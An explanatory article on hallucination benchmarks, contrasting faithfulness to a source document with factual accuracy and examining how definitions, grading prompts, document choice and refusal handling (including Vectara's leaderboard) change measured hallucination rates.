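# Faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy in hallucination benchmarks

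## Two standards for judging what a model says

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting how a text is likely to continue. Their output is usually fluent whether or not it is right. Researchers call the wrong or baseless parts hallucinations, and they have built many benchmarks (fixed sets of test material with a scoring rule) to measure how often models produce them. The score is typically a hallucination rate, the share of a model's outputs counted as hallucinated. Public leaderboards rank models by these rates.

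Hallucination can mean that a model states something its source document does not support, or that it states something false about the world. These failures often coincide, but either can occur without the other, and benchmarks differ in which they count.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might mark this reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on open questions might not, because it is true.

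### The basic terms

A *source document* is the text that a user or a program puts in the prompt for the model to summarise or answer from. *Faithfulness* is whether that document supports what the model says, regardless of whether it is true. *Factuality* is whether what the model says is true, regardless of what any supplied document contains. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, and Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopted it in their *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. Ji and colleagues point out that some researchers treat the source document as the "fact", so "factuality" in a paper's title can mean faithfulness. A paper's scoring rule is therefore a safer guide than its title to which standard it uses.

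The *reference standard* is whatever a benchmark checks statements against: a source document, a stored answer, Wikipedia, the web, or the model's training data. A faithfulness benchmark includes the source document in the test. A factuality benchmark must rely on a record of the world, which can be incomplete or out of date. Liu and colleagues add a rule for which source takes priority when two conflict, which designers can easily leave unstated. The disagreement in the Holmes case is entirely about that rule.

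A *claim* is a single checkable statement extracted from a longer answer. "The company opened a factory in Leeds in March" contains at least two claims, one about the place and one about the month. Some benchmarks count claims and others count whole answers, in which case one bad claim can get an otherwise good answer labeled as hallucinated. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives exact rules for whole answers. Under its faithfulness rule, an answer is hallucinated if the reference fails to support at least one of its claims. Under its factual-correctness rule, an answer is hallucinated if at least one claim either contradicts the reference or is a specific statement, such as a date or a name, that is untrue. Failing to support a claim is a much weaker condition than contradicting it, and most of the problems described below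 come from confusing the two.

A *closed-book question* is one that the model must answer from what it learned in training, without a document or search. The name comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares the model to a student taking an exam without the textbook. An *abstention* is a response in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. An abstention makes no claim about the subject, so it cannot be false under either standard, but a benchmark still has to classify it. The question-answering benchmark *HalluScore* (2026) counts "I don't know" as an error but not as a hallucination.

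In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and puts them in the prompt. The model then answers from those passages instead of relying on memory alone. Its answer can be judged by whether it is faithful to the passages or by whether it is factually accurate. The company Vectara, in *Hallucination Detection: Commercial vs Open Source*, defines a hallucination in RAG as text that the supplied context does not support. By that definition, an answer copied correctly from an outdated web page is not a hallucination, even though it gives the user false information.

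### One company report, four outcomes

An invented example shows all the combinations. A manufacturer called Halden Pumps publishes this report: "Halden Pumps sold 4,200 pumps in 2025. It opened its second factory, in Leeds, in March 2025. The company employs 310 people." The factory actually opened in May, but the rest of the report is correct. A user asks several models to summarise the report, and their summaries include the following sentences.

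| Sentence in a summary | Does the report support it? | Is it true? | Faithfulness benchmark | Factuality benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden sold 4,200 pumps in 2025. | Yes | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| The Leeds factory opened in March 2025. | Yes | No | Accepts | Counts as hallucination |
| The Leeds factory opened in May 2025. | No | Yes | Counts as hallucination | Accepts |
| Halden employs 500 people. | No | No | Counts as hallucination | Counts as hallucination |

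The benchmarks score the sales figure and the staff number the same way, but they score the two dates in opposite ways. A model that repeats the misprint is faithful to the source but factually wrong, and one that corrects it from memory is the reverse. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) makes the same four-way division, using a passage about Taylor Swift that gives the title of her album *1989* as "1988".

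A true sentence can be unsupported because it contradicts the source, as the May date does, or because it adds information that is not in the source. A summary would do the second if it correctly said that Halden has its head office in Hull, because the report does not mention a head office. Many papers call contradictions intrinsic and additions extrinsic, though they do not all define the terms the same way.

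A closed-book benchmark provides no document, so the table's column on support does not apply and answers are judged only on truth. Other scoring rules do not follow the table's divisions. The factual-correctness rule of Valjakka and colleagues counts any claim that conflicts with the reference as a hallucination. If the Halden report were the reference, the May date would be a hallucination despite being true, while the head office in Hull would pass because the report does not mention it. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose, a claim is a hallucination only if it is false according to the reference, not merely unknown. The head office would therefore count only if the benchmark's designer assumed that the report describes the company completely, so that anything missing from it is false.

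Suppose a model's summaries contain 100 claims: 80 supported and true, 4 supported and false, 12 unsupported and true, and 4 unsupported and false. Counted per claim, the hallucination rate is 16% by faithfulness (12 + 4) and 8% by factuality (4 + 4). Now suppose the documents are inaccurate and the model copies them closely, so that 12 claims are supported and false and only 4 are unsupported and true. The rate is then 8% by faithfulness and 16% by factuality. Neither standard is stricter in general, and no fixed correction converts one rate into the other.

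### Where the two usages came from

Ji and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it described the useful invention of detail, for instance in sharpening a low-resolution image. Research on machine translation gave it a negative sense. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". A translation always has a source text, so it was clear what the output should match.

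Summarisation also has a source text, and the researchers who adopted the term "hallucination" kept that text as the standard. Maynez and colleagues defined a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document, even if that part is true. They applied this definition to one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles, with three trained annotators judging each summary. For the four automatic systems they tested, between 73% and 79% of summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as hallucinated. The same was true of 76.9% of the sentences that BBC journalists had written for those articles.

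The journalists had mostly added background that the rest of the article did not contain. Maynez and colleagues presumed those sentences to be true and did not check them, so there is no measured rate of factual errors to compare with the 76.9%, but it would presumably be close to zero. The choice of standard made less difference for the 2020 systems. The best system produced faithful summaries for 26.9% of the articles, and accepting unsupported but true summaries as well raised the figure only to 34.7%, because over 90% of its hallucinations were wrong. The gap between the standards probably widens as a writer knows more, since a knowledgeable writer has more true things to add. Among the systems Maynez and colleagues tested, the one pretrained on a large body of text made the most true additions, which hints at this pattern.

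The other usage developed in work on models that answer from memory. Roberts and colleagues trained a model called T5 to answer trivia and web-search questions with no text to consult, and remarked that it "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". Since the model had no source text, "hallucinates" could only mean that the answers were false. Ji and colleagues, surveying the field two years later, still defined hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source, but observed that work on question answering treated world knowledge as the source. Under that broader meaning of "source", a definition written for documents could cover any false statement.

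Chatbots then brought both usages into the same product, since one system may summarise a contract and answer a history question within a minute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) separates *closed-domain* hallucinations from *open-domain* ones. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when a model told to use only a given text, such as an article it is summarising, adds information from elsewhere. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world that refers to no particular text. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. Newcomers can easily confuse *closed-domain* with *closed-book*, which means that the model is given no document.

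Separating faithfulness from factual accuracy did not become general practice. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial environments in which every fact is known, cites several recent audits that found the field has no single stable definition of hallucination and often uses one label for both inconsistency with a source and errors of world knowledge.

### What goes wrong with the wrong test

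The hallucination rate on a closed-book trivia benchmark measures recall of public facts, so an accountancy firm can't use it to judge how faithfully a model would summarise its clients' private reports. A model can be poor at recall and still usable when given a text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence of this from small models trained on anonymised text so that they would pick up few facts. At the 3-billion-parameter size, closed-book accuracy fell from 40.3% to 3.8% on one question set and from 39.7% to 1.9% on another. On questions that came with a passage, however, models of this type were better calibrated than ordinary ones, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely (an average gap of 0.091 against 0.128). This evidence is indirect, because calibration is not the same as faithfulness. But a firm that chose by trivia score would have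 rejected these models without finding out how they handle documents.

The firm would make another mistake if it checked the finished summaries for truth. A summary of the Halden report that gives May as the opening date would pass, even though the report gives March. An auditor who compares the report with the company's records needs to know about the March date, because an audit is meant to find such discrepancies, and the summary removes this one without any indication. A summary that correctly reproduced March would fail, and the client's misprint would be counted as the model's error.

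The opposite mistake is to judge answers to open questions by whether a stored reference supports them. For example, a benchmark might ask who wrote *Middlemarch* and store "George Eliot" as the answer. A model replies that George Eliot wrote it, that this was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, and that the novel appeared in 1871 and 1872. All of that is true, but the stored answer supports only the first part, so under a strict support rule the whole reply counts as a hallucination.

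Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the wording of grading instructions changes the hallucination rate. They took 300 questions from three common question sets, collected answers from three small open models, and had a person label all 900 answers for factual correctness, using outside sources where the reference did not settle the matter. A second person independently labelled a third of the answers and agreed well with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Other language models then graded the same answers under differently worded instructions. In the starkest case, GPT-5.4 graded the same 300 answers from Mistral-7B under each set of instructions. The human labels put the hallucination rate at 51%, counted per answer. When the instructions described hallucination in terms of support from the reference, GPT-5.4 flagged 99% of the answers,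 including 144 that the human had passed. When the instructions distinguished a missing detail from a contradicted one, the rate fell to about 59%.

The effect was smaller with other graders. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same support-based instructions and the same answers, gave a figure of about 54%, apparently because it applied the wording more leniently. A benchmark designer therefore cannot tell from the instructions alone how large the distortion will be. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the elaborations from the answers and repeated the support-based grading, the share of correct answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which ties the distortion to the extra detail. All these error counts use factual correctness as the standard. If the 300 questions had come with documents and the users had wanted answers drawn only from them, many of the same flags would have been right.

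## What "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" mean in different papers

Many papers count "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations separately, but "extrinsic" alone has at least three meanings: material that a summary brings in from outside the document, a statement that the document neither supports nor contradicts, and a statement that is inconsistent with the model's training data. The first step in building or reading a benchmark is to establish which definition it uses, because the same output can be an intrinsic hallucination in one paper, an extrinsic one in another, and no hallucination in a third.

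### The original definitions

Maynez and colleagues sort hallucinations by where their material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination uses terms or ideas from the document but misrepresents them. An extrinsic hallucination introduces material that the document does not contain. They do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader could infer from the document, as hallucinations.

Their main example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary mentioned "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article, but nothing in it confirms that Khan had held the office, so this error is intrinsic. Another system wrote about "Nigel Goldsmith". The article does not mention a Nigel, so that error is extrinsic.

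Hallucinations of either kind can be true. The BBC's own summary of the article correctly gives the year of the election as 2016, but Maynez and colleagues class the year as extrinsic because the article doesn't mention it. As an example of a true intrinsic hallucination, they describe a journalist who writes "President Obama" after reading an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting the two. They call true cases of either kind *factual hallucinations*.

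They separated the two kinds because each points to a different fault in the system. Intrinsic errors suggest that the system represented the document badly or failed to draw inferences from it. Extrinsic errors suggest that the system stopped following the document and continued the text freely.

### What the annotators found

The articles came from XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with a one-sentence introduction written by a journalist. Maynez and colleagues used 500 of these articles, each with five summaries, one from the journalist and one from each of four systems. The annotators, who were told to ignore the quality of the summary, labelled every unsupported stretch of text intrinsic or extrinsic. As with the overall rates, a summary counted towards a category only if all three annotators gave at least one of its words that label.

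In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true. The table gives the results as percentages of each writer's 500 summaries, except in the last column, which is the third column divided by the second.

| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic and true | True share of extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen (can copy words from the article) | 19.9% | 63.3% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
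| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| BertS2S (pretrained on a large body of text) | 16.9% | 64.1% | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | not checked | not checked |

Extrinsic hallucinations were three to four times as common as intrinsic ones in the systems' summaries, and ten times as common in the journalists'. Few of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were true. The paper's figure for BertS2S is over 90% wrong, but the correct figure is slightly under 90%. The error seems to come from reading 6.6%, the share of all 500 summaries with true extrinsic hallucinations, as a share of only the hallucinated summaries. BertS2S's intrinsic hallucinations were true about as often (1.8% of summaries out of the 16.9% that had them, or 10.7%), but that is only nine summaries.

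These shares probably understate how many individual additions were true, because annotators judged each summary as a whole. A summary with the correct year and an invented politician counted as false. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) makes the related criticism that the annotators often marked an entire summary as one hallucinated stretch. It instead labels individual names and other entities in 800 summaries by a newer system called BART. It leaves out intrinsic hallucinations, so its results cover only the extrinsic half of the original scheme.

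The instructions treated any summary that contradicted the article as not factual, even if the summary was correct. If the study had included the Halden Pumps report, a summary that corrected the factory's opening date from March to May would have failed both the support check and the truth check. The factual column therefore measures truth only for statements that do not conflict with the article.

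Counting words instead of summaries also changes which system looks better. PTGen had extrinsic hallucinations in slightly fewer summaries than BertS2S, but its hallucinated stretches were longer. Annotators marked 12,075 of its words as extrinsic, compared with 9,302 for BertS2S.

### How a survey changed the definitions

Ji and colleagues wanted terms that would also work for dialogue, translation and descriptions of data tables. Their survey defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For example, if an article says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that says 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If an article about COVID-19 vaccines does not mention China, a summary that says China has started clinical trials contains an extrinsic one.

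The survey presents this as the existing categorisation, and the two versions agree on many sentences, but they differ on the examples that Maynez and colleagues used to explain intrinsic hallucination. The article about Goldsmith neither states nor rules out that Khan had been mayor, so "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" becomes extrinsic under the survey's wording. "President Obama" also becomes extrinsic. The Ebola example may change from extrinsic to intrinsic, since the year 2021 appears nowhere in the source and the 2020 definition could make it extrinsic. A benchmark that quotes the survey's definitions but reuses the 2020 labels will therefore have some labels that do not fit its definitions.

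The survey also broadened what could count as a source. For a system that describes a table of basketball results, the source is the table. For a chatbot, it can be the earlier conversation, a set of supplied facts, or both. For question answering, world knowledge served as the source, and Ji and colleagues described most of the research as dealing with intrinsic hallucination. One of their examples of intrinsic hallucination is an answer that describes the Dow Jones Industrial Average as an index of 30 stock indexes, when it is an index of companies. Many later papers would call a factual error made from memory extrinsic, even though they often cite this survey for the term.

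### Schemes that include factual errors

As chatbots answered more questions without source documents, some researchers put factual errors in a separate category. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes two widely cited surveys from 2023 that did this. Huang and colleagues divided hallucinations into *factuality* hallucinations, which contradict or fabricate facts, and *faithfulness* hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the answer's own logic. Zhang and colleagues divided them into *input-conflicting*, *context-conflicting* and *fact-conflicting* hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues use "context" to mean what the model has already written, while Huang and colleagues use it to mean the material that the user supplied.

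The division into factuality and faithfulness is still in use. *HalluScore*, a set of 827 Arabic questions published in 2026, defines its terms this way and classifies unsupported content as a faithfulness hallucination even if it is correct.

Maynez and colleagues, like Ji and colleagues, count an extrinsic addition to a summary as a faithfulness error even if it is true. The common reading of the older terms, in which "intrinsic" means a faithfulness error and "extrinsic" means a factual error, therefore matches neither original definition. A reader who applied it to the XSum study would wrongly conclude that 73.1% of the journalists' sentences contained factual errors.

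HalluLens, a benchmark from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives the terms a third meaning. Three of its authors, including Ji, also wrote the 2022 survey. HalluLens redefines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and that the input can neither support nor refute. An intrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the input. The paper classifies a false statement that agrees with the training data as a factuality error, not a hallucination.

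In two places, Bang and colleagues count as intrinsic both statements that contradict the input and statements that are absent from it. Under the survey's definitions, such unsupported additions were the standard case of extrinsic hallucination. Their two categories also overlap, since an addition that is absent from the input and conflicts with the training data meets both of Bang and colleagues' definitions.

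### Three outputs under six schemes

Three outputs show how far the schemes differ. The first is the earlier summary that correctly adds that Halden's head office is in Hull. The other two are examples from Bang and colleagues. In one, after the 2024 Paris Games, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names the Tokyo Games, held in 2021. In the other, a model is asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and describes its unusual collection of novels.

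| Scheme | True addition (head office) | Outdated answer (Tokyo) | Invented bookshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic, and a factual hallucination | Outside the scheme (no document) | Outside the scheme (no document) |
| Ji and colleagues | Extrinsic | Intrinsic, if world knowledge is the source | Intrinsic if the record of the world rules the shop out, otherwise extrinsic |
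| Huang and colleagues | Faithfulness hallucination, if "inconsistent" covers additions | Factuality hallucination | Factuality hallucination |
| Zhang and colleagues | Probably none, since it conflicts with nothing | Fact-conflicting | Fact-conflicting |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | Factuality error, not a hallucination | Extrinsic |
| Liu and colleagues | Hallucination only if the benchmark treats the report as complete | Hallucination if the reference is up to date | Hallucination if the reference rules the shop out |

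Some of these entries are judgement calls. The terms "input-conflicting" and "context inconsistency" do not specify how to classify a harmless addition, so benchmark developers who adopt either scheme have to write their own rule.

Each scheme requires a different test. In Maynez and colleagues' scheme, the benchmark supplies a document and someone checks each statement against it, using outside sources only to find out which unsupported statements are true. The survey's version adds a decision about whether each unsupported statement contradicts the source or goes beyond it. Where there is no document, the designer must also choose a record of the world to check against. The schemes of Huang and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues each require checking a model's output against a document, against established facts, and for consistency with itself.

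HalluLens classifies tests that check answers against a supplied document as tests of intrinsic hallucination only. To test extrinsic hallucination, it requires some questions whose answers were in the training data, others about things that could not have been in that data, and a record of when the model refuses to answer. It leaves current facts to a separate factuality benchmark.

### The case for separating hallucination from factuality

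The answers about Tokyo and the bookshop are both false, but for different reasons. Tokyo was the correct answer when the model's training data ended. The model reproduced what it had learned, but a later Games had made the answer false. The description of the bookshop was never correct, and nothing in the training data supported it.

The remedies differ too. Bang and colleagues point out that a model can reduce hallucination by declining to answer when uncertain, but this adds nothing to its knowledge. Newer training data or a search tool would correct the Olympics answer, but might leave the model just as likely to describe shops that do not exist. A developer who has only a combined error rate cannot tell which problem to work on. If the benchmark keeps its answers up to date, the combined rate for an unchanged model will also rise each year, even though the model is no more likely to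 invent things.

Bang and colleagues also argue that factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. A model's training data is definite even when the truth is disputed. They accept that, under their definition, a statement supported anywhere in the training data is not a hallucination. A model that repeats a popular myth has learned it from its training data, so they class TruthfulQA, a well-known set of questions that invite common misconceptions, as a factuality benchmark.

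This is a good argument for recording the causes of errors separately. It is harder to turn into a scoring rule, because outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models. HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a substitute for the training data, assuming that most advanced models were trained on it. It builds its short questions and its long-answer task, LongWiki, from Wikipedia pages and checks answers against Wikipedia.

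Suppose a model gives a date that differs from Wikipedia's but appears on a hundred other websites in the model's training data. The benchmark counts this as a hallucination, although by the written definition it isn't one, since part of the training data supports it. The benchmark can also miss a hallucination if a Wikipedia page has changed since the model was trained, because an answer can match the new page without any support in the training data. No one can say how often either error happens without access to that data.

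With Wikipedia as the reference, the test is close to an ordinary factuality test restricted to topics that the model has probably seen. Bang and colleagues' results support this, since their short-question test ranked models similarly to SimpleQA, a factuality benchmark that takes about 80% of its questions from Wikipedia. Similar rankings do not prove that the concepts are the same, because the concepts differ on outdated answers and learned falsehoods, and a test built from stable encyclopaedia facts contains few of either.

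The questions about invented things avoid some of this difficulty. If a shop does not exist and a web search does not find its name, the training data almost certainly contains nothing about it, so there is no need to search the data. But a confident description of the shop is also factually wrong, so these questions cannot show that the two standards differ.

Training data may be more useful for explaining an error than for finding it. Liu and colleagues mention HALoGEN, a benchmark that first finds false statements by checking claims against outside sources, then sorts them by whether the incorrect fact was in the training data. This keeps the distinction that HalluLens draws without making the error count depend on data that may be unavailable.

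### Stating the reference instead

Liu and colleagues instead let each benchmark choose its own standard but require it to specify three things that are often left implicit. The *reference world* is whatever determines what is true for the task, such as a document, a database or the position of the pieces in a game. The *view* is the part of that world that the model has access to. The *conflict policy* is the rule for which source takes priority when sources conflict, as in the Sherlock Holmes example.

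With these fixed, a truth function *T* assigns each claim *c* made in response to an input *x* one of three values: true, false or unknown. An answer is a hallucination if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one of its claims. In summarisation, the reference world and the view are usually the same document. When a model answers a question from memory, the view is empty but the reference world still exists. One of the paper's examples is a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The prize went to Jon Fosse, so the claim is false against the official record even though the model had no access to that record.

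HalluLens names the training data as its reference world but tests against Wikipedia. Under the rule proposed by Liu and colleagues, it would have to name Wikipedia, preferably with the date of the copy. Including the date also partly answers the HalluLens argument. The Tokyo answer is true against a copy from September 2023 and false against one from 2025, so a designer who wants to avoid penalising models for their age can choose the earlier copy without seeing any training data. Learned myths would still count as errors because they would be false against either copy.

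The third truth value, unknown, can let an invented claim pass. In another example, a retrieved document says that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model replies that its capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that it has two million inhabitants. Liu and colleagues mark the capital and its location as false but the population as unknown, because no source gives a figure for the fictional country. The answer counts as a hallucination because of the false claims about the capital. If the model had invented only the population, the answer would have passed. A benchmark meant to catch invented claims would need to count unknown claims separately, or treat the reference as complete.

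Liu and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that hallucination is mainly a matter of confidence, since models guess when they should admit uncertainty. They agree that abstaining prevents false statements, but note that a web-browsing model that does not know a page has a "Submit" button will still fail to submit the form. Another objection is that summarisation, question answering and web browsing need different engineering, so a shared definition is of little practical use. They answer that the shared terms explain how a model can improve on a summarisation benchmark and get worse on factual questions, because the two use different reference worlds.

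They also concede that open questions have no complete reference world and that sources can disagree without it being obvious which should prevail. A designer therefore has to settle for a limited, dated reference and measure consistency with that. Two benchmarks could follow the proposal exactly and still give the same answer opposite labels, but a reader could see why the labels differ.

### A benchmark with a fully known world

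*HalluWorld*, published in May 2026 by a group that overlaps with the one that proposed the definition, avoids the problem of incomplete references by using small worlds that a computer can describe fully. The worlds are grid-based games with rooms, doors, fires and floods (839 questions), chess (350), and records from an AI agent working at a Linux command line (529). Models read descriptions or logs and answer questions about objects in view, earlier events, the effects of actions, and matters that the evidence may leave open. Some questions combine several of these.

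The designers can vary one component of the definition at a time. They change the view by hiding the chessboard or presenting a room as a list instead of a drawing. They test the conflict policy, which gives priority to direct observation in the games, with signposts that contradict what the model has observed.

In the grid games, GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall hallucination rate, at 5.0% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini the highest, at 28.1%. Rates varied widely by type of question. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what was directly visible and 25.3% of those about causes and effects. Even accurate written notices could raise the rate. On one game level, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated on 42.0% of questions with a correct notice board present and 28.4% without it.

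Extra reasoning did not help consistently. With extended thinking, Opus 4.6's rate on causal questions in the grid games rose from 20.1% to 25.2%, while GPT-5.5's overall rate in chess fell from 48.3% without thinking to 0.3% with it. Questions that called for "cannot determine" were among the easiest in the games but the hardest in the command-line records, where GPT-5.5 got 23.1% of them wrong and at most 2.8% of any other kind.

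The scoring of those questions adds a sensible rule to the benchmark's definition of hallucination. Liu and colleagues' definition requires a claim to be false, but the scoring marks a model as hallucinating whenever it gives a definite answer on insufficient evidence, even if the answer happens to be right. One could argue that such an answer still meets the definition because it falsely implies that the evidence is sufficient.

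The labels are also less automatic in the command-line setting than in the games. GPT-5.4 wrote the command-line questions from the records and rated whether each had a clear answer, so its mistakes could affect what counts as correct. Comparisons between models in this setting also need care, because reasoning models could produce up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word), while other models were limited to 256.

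Many of the errors that *HalluWorld* counts as hallucinations would look like miscalculations to a summarisation researcher. For example, a model hallucinates under this definition if it misjudges which floor tiles will be under water two steps later, because it has made a false claim about the reference world. The state of that world is known exactly, so the labels are far more reliable than most human annotation of news summaries could be. However, a low hallucination rate on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model will stay faithful to a client's report or recall facts correctly.

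## Building a test of faithfulness to a document

A firm that wants to know whether a model will stay faithful to its clients' reports needs to test the model on similar documents. The test's designer has to choose the documents, the task and the wording of the prompt, and decide how to handle refusals to answer. Vectara has run a public leaderboard of this kind since 2023. In November 2025 the company replaced most parts of the test at once, and the hallucination rates of some well-known models rose several-fold.

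Vectara asks a model to summarise a set of articles. It then uses a detector, an automatic system that decides whether one text supports another, to compare each summary with its article and score it from 0 to 1. Vectara's detector is called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the share of hallucinated summaries, excluding any articles the model did not summarise.

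In the documentation for its *hallucination-leaderboard*, as of August 2025, Vectara gives two reasons for testing summaries. Outsiders do not know what data each model was trained on, and a detector that could judge any statement without a reference would need to know at least as much as the models under test. Supplying an article to summarize removes both problems. Vectara also calls the result a good analogue of how truthful models are overall, but this doesn't follow, because a summary that repeats an error in the article would pass.

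### Choosing the documents

The original leaderboard used about 1,000 short documents. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), most of whose writers worked at Vectara, lists BBC News, CNN, Wikipedia and the Daily Mail among the sources. It gives a median length of about 217 words, with a quarter of the documents at 42 words or fewer and a quarter at 424 or more. A 42-word passage is two or three sentences long, so a competent model has few opportunities to make a mistake.

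By August 2025 the test no longer separated the better models. Twenty-five of them had rates of 1.9% or lower, and on 1,000 documents a difference of 0.1 percentage points is a single summary, which is well within the sampling error. For a rate *p* of 1.4% and *n* = 1,000 documents, the usual formula for the sampling error of a proportion, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives about 0.37 points, so the 95% margin is roughly 0.7 points either way. With 7,700 documents the margin would be under 0.3 points. These margins cover only the error from sampling the articles and leave out the detector's own mistakes, which a larger set of articles does not reduce.

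The new leaderboard has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in ten fields including law, medicine, finance and technology. Vectara classes 3,792 of them as low complexity and 3,939 as high complexity. Its low-complexity example is a first-person news feature about panic attacks. Its high-complexity example, from a signal processor's manual, explains which input pins determine the order in which the device tries to start up. A summary of the manual could get one digit wrong or swap two pin ranges, and few readers would notice.

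Rates on the new board are higher for complex articles than for simple ones, and they generally rise with length. Part of the effect of length may come from counting whole summaries. If a summary fails when any sentence in it is unsupported, and each sentence independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, then about 3% of three-sentence summaries will fail, compared with 33% of forty-sentence summaries. A model that writes longer summaries of longer documents could therefore score much worse on them, even with the same error rate per sentence. A designer who mixes lengths should report results by length, or count claims as well as summaries.

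Rates also vary by field, so an accountancy firm would learn more from a few hundred financial reports than from the average over all ten fields. The test should include some documents whose contents differ from what a model is likely to remember. If every document is accurate and widely known, a correct sentence in a summary could have come from the document or from the model's memory, and the test wouldn't show which.

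### What the prompt forbids

Whether an unsupported addition is the model's fault depends on the prompt. A user who requests a helpful summary of the Halden report might welcome being told that the head office is in Hull. If the prompt does not rule out such additions, a faithfulness benchmark penalises the model for a reasonable reading of its instructions.

The original prompt told the model that it was a chatbot answering questions using data and that it had to stick to the text of the passage. It then asked for a concise summary "covering the core pieces of information described". The new prompt asks for a "concise and factual summary" and limits the model to the information in the passage, adding "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." It also forbids any preamble, caps the summary at 20% of the passage's length and requires the model to keep the passage's tone.

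The ban on internal knowledge supplies the conflict policy that Liu and colleagues want every benchmark to state. A model told only to be "factual" might correct Halden's opening date from March to May. Under the first rule it must keep March, so a summary that says May both departs from the source and breaks an explicit instruction.

Vectara's ban on inference is stricter than the definition that Maynez and colleagues used, which allows anything a reader could infer from the document. The Halden report gives sales of 4,200 pumps and a staff of 310, so a reader can infer that the company sold between 13 and 14 pumps per employee. A summary with that figure is faithful under the Maynez definition but breaks the rule in Vectara's prompt. The detector might still accept the figure, because it scores only whether the article supports the summary.

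The ban is still useful because many inferences are less certain than a division. A model might conclude from the opening of a second factory that Halden was operating two factories at the end of 2025, although the report does not say that the first one stayed open. Annotators and detectors are likely to disagree about such sentences, and a prompt that discourages them leaves fewer doubtful cases to score. However, the result then applies only to summaries that restate the text. A firm whose staff want summaries that draw conclusions should test models with a prompt that asks for them, because a model that restates text accurately may still reason badly from it.

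The benchmark does not check whether a summary is good under either prompt. The newsletter ThePrompt's *Hallucination Leaderboard* objected to the original version because a model could copy parts of the article and never make a mistake. This objection still applies, since copying the opening fifth of an article would satisfy the length cap and produce a summary that the article fully supports, however much it left out. The new prompt also drops the request to cover the core information.

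### Refusals and very short answers

Vectara also publishes each model's *answer rate*, which is the share of articles that the model summarised, and the average length of its summaries in words. Both figures help to show whether a model has a low hallucination rate because it summarised fewer articles or wrote shorter summaries.

Suppose two models each receive 1,000 articles. The first summarises them all and hallucinates in 40 summaries. The second would have hallucinated on the same 40, but it refuses 100 articles, including 20 of those 40. On Vectara's rule, the first model's rate is 4% and the second's is 2.2% (20 of 900), although the second is no more accurate on any article it summarises. If refusals counted as failures, the second model would fail on 12% of the articles. The better rule depends on how the summaries will be used. A law firm may prefer a refusal to an invented clause,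 while a news service that has to publish a summary of every story can't use a refusal.

On the August 2025 table, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct ranks above OpenAI's GPT-4, with a hallucination rate of 1.1% compared with 1.8%. But Kimi's answer rate is 89.5%, while GPT-4's is 100%. If the hallucination rates hold for all of each model's summaries, Kimi delivered an acceptable summary for about 88.5% of the documents and GPT-4 for about 98.2%. Vectara attributes refusals on the old board to content filters that reacted to trigger words in harmless text, so Kimi did not necessarily refuse articles because they were hard.

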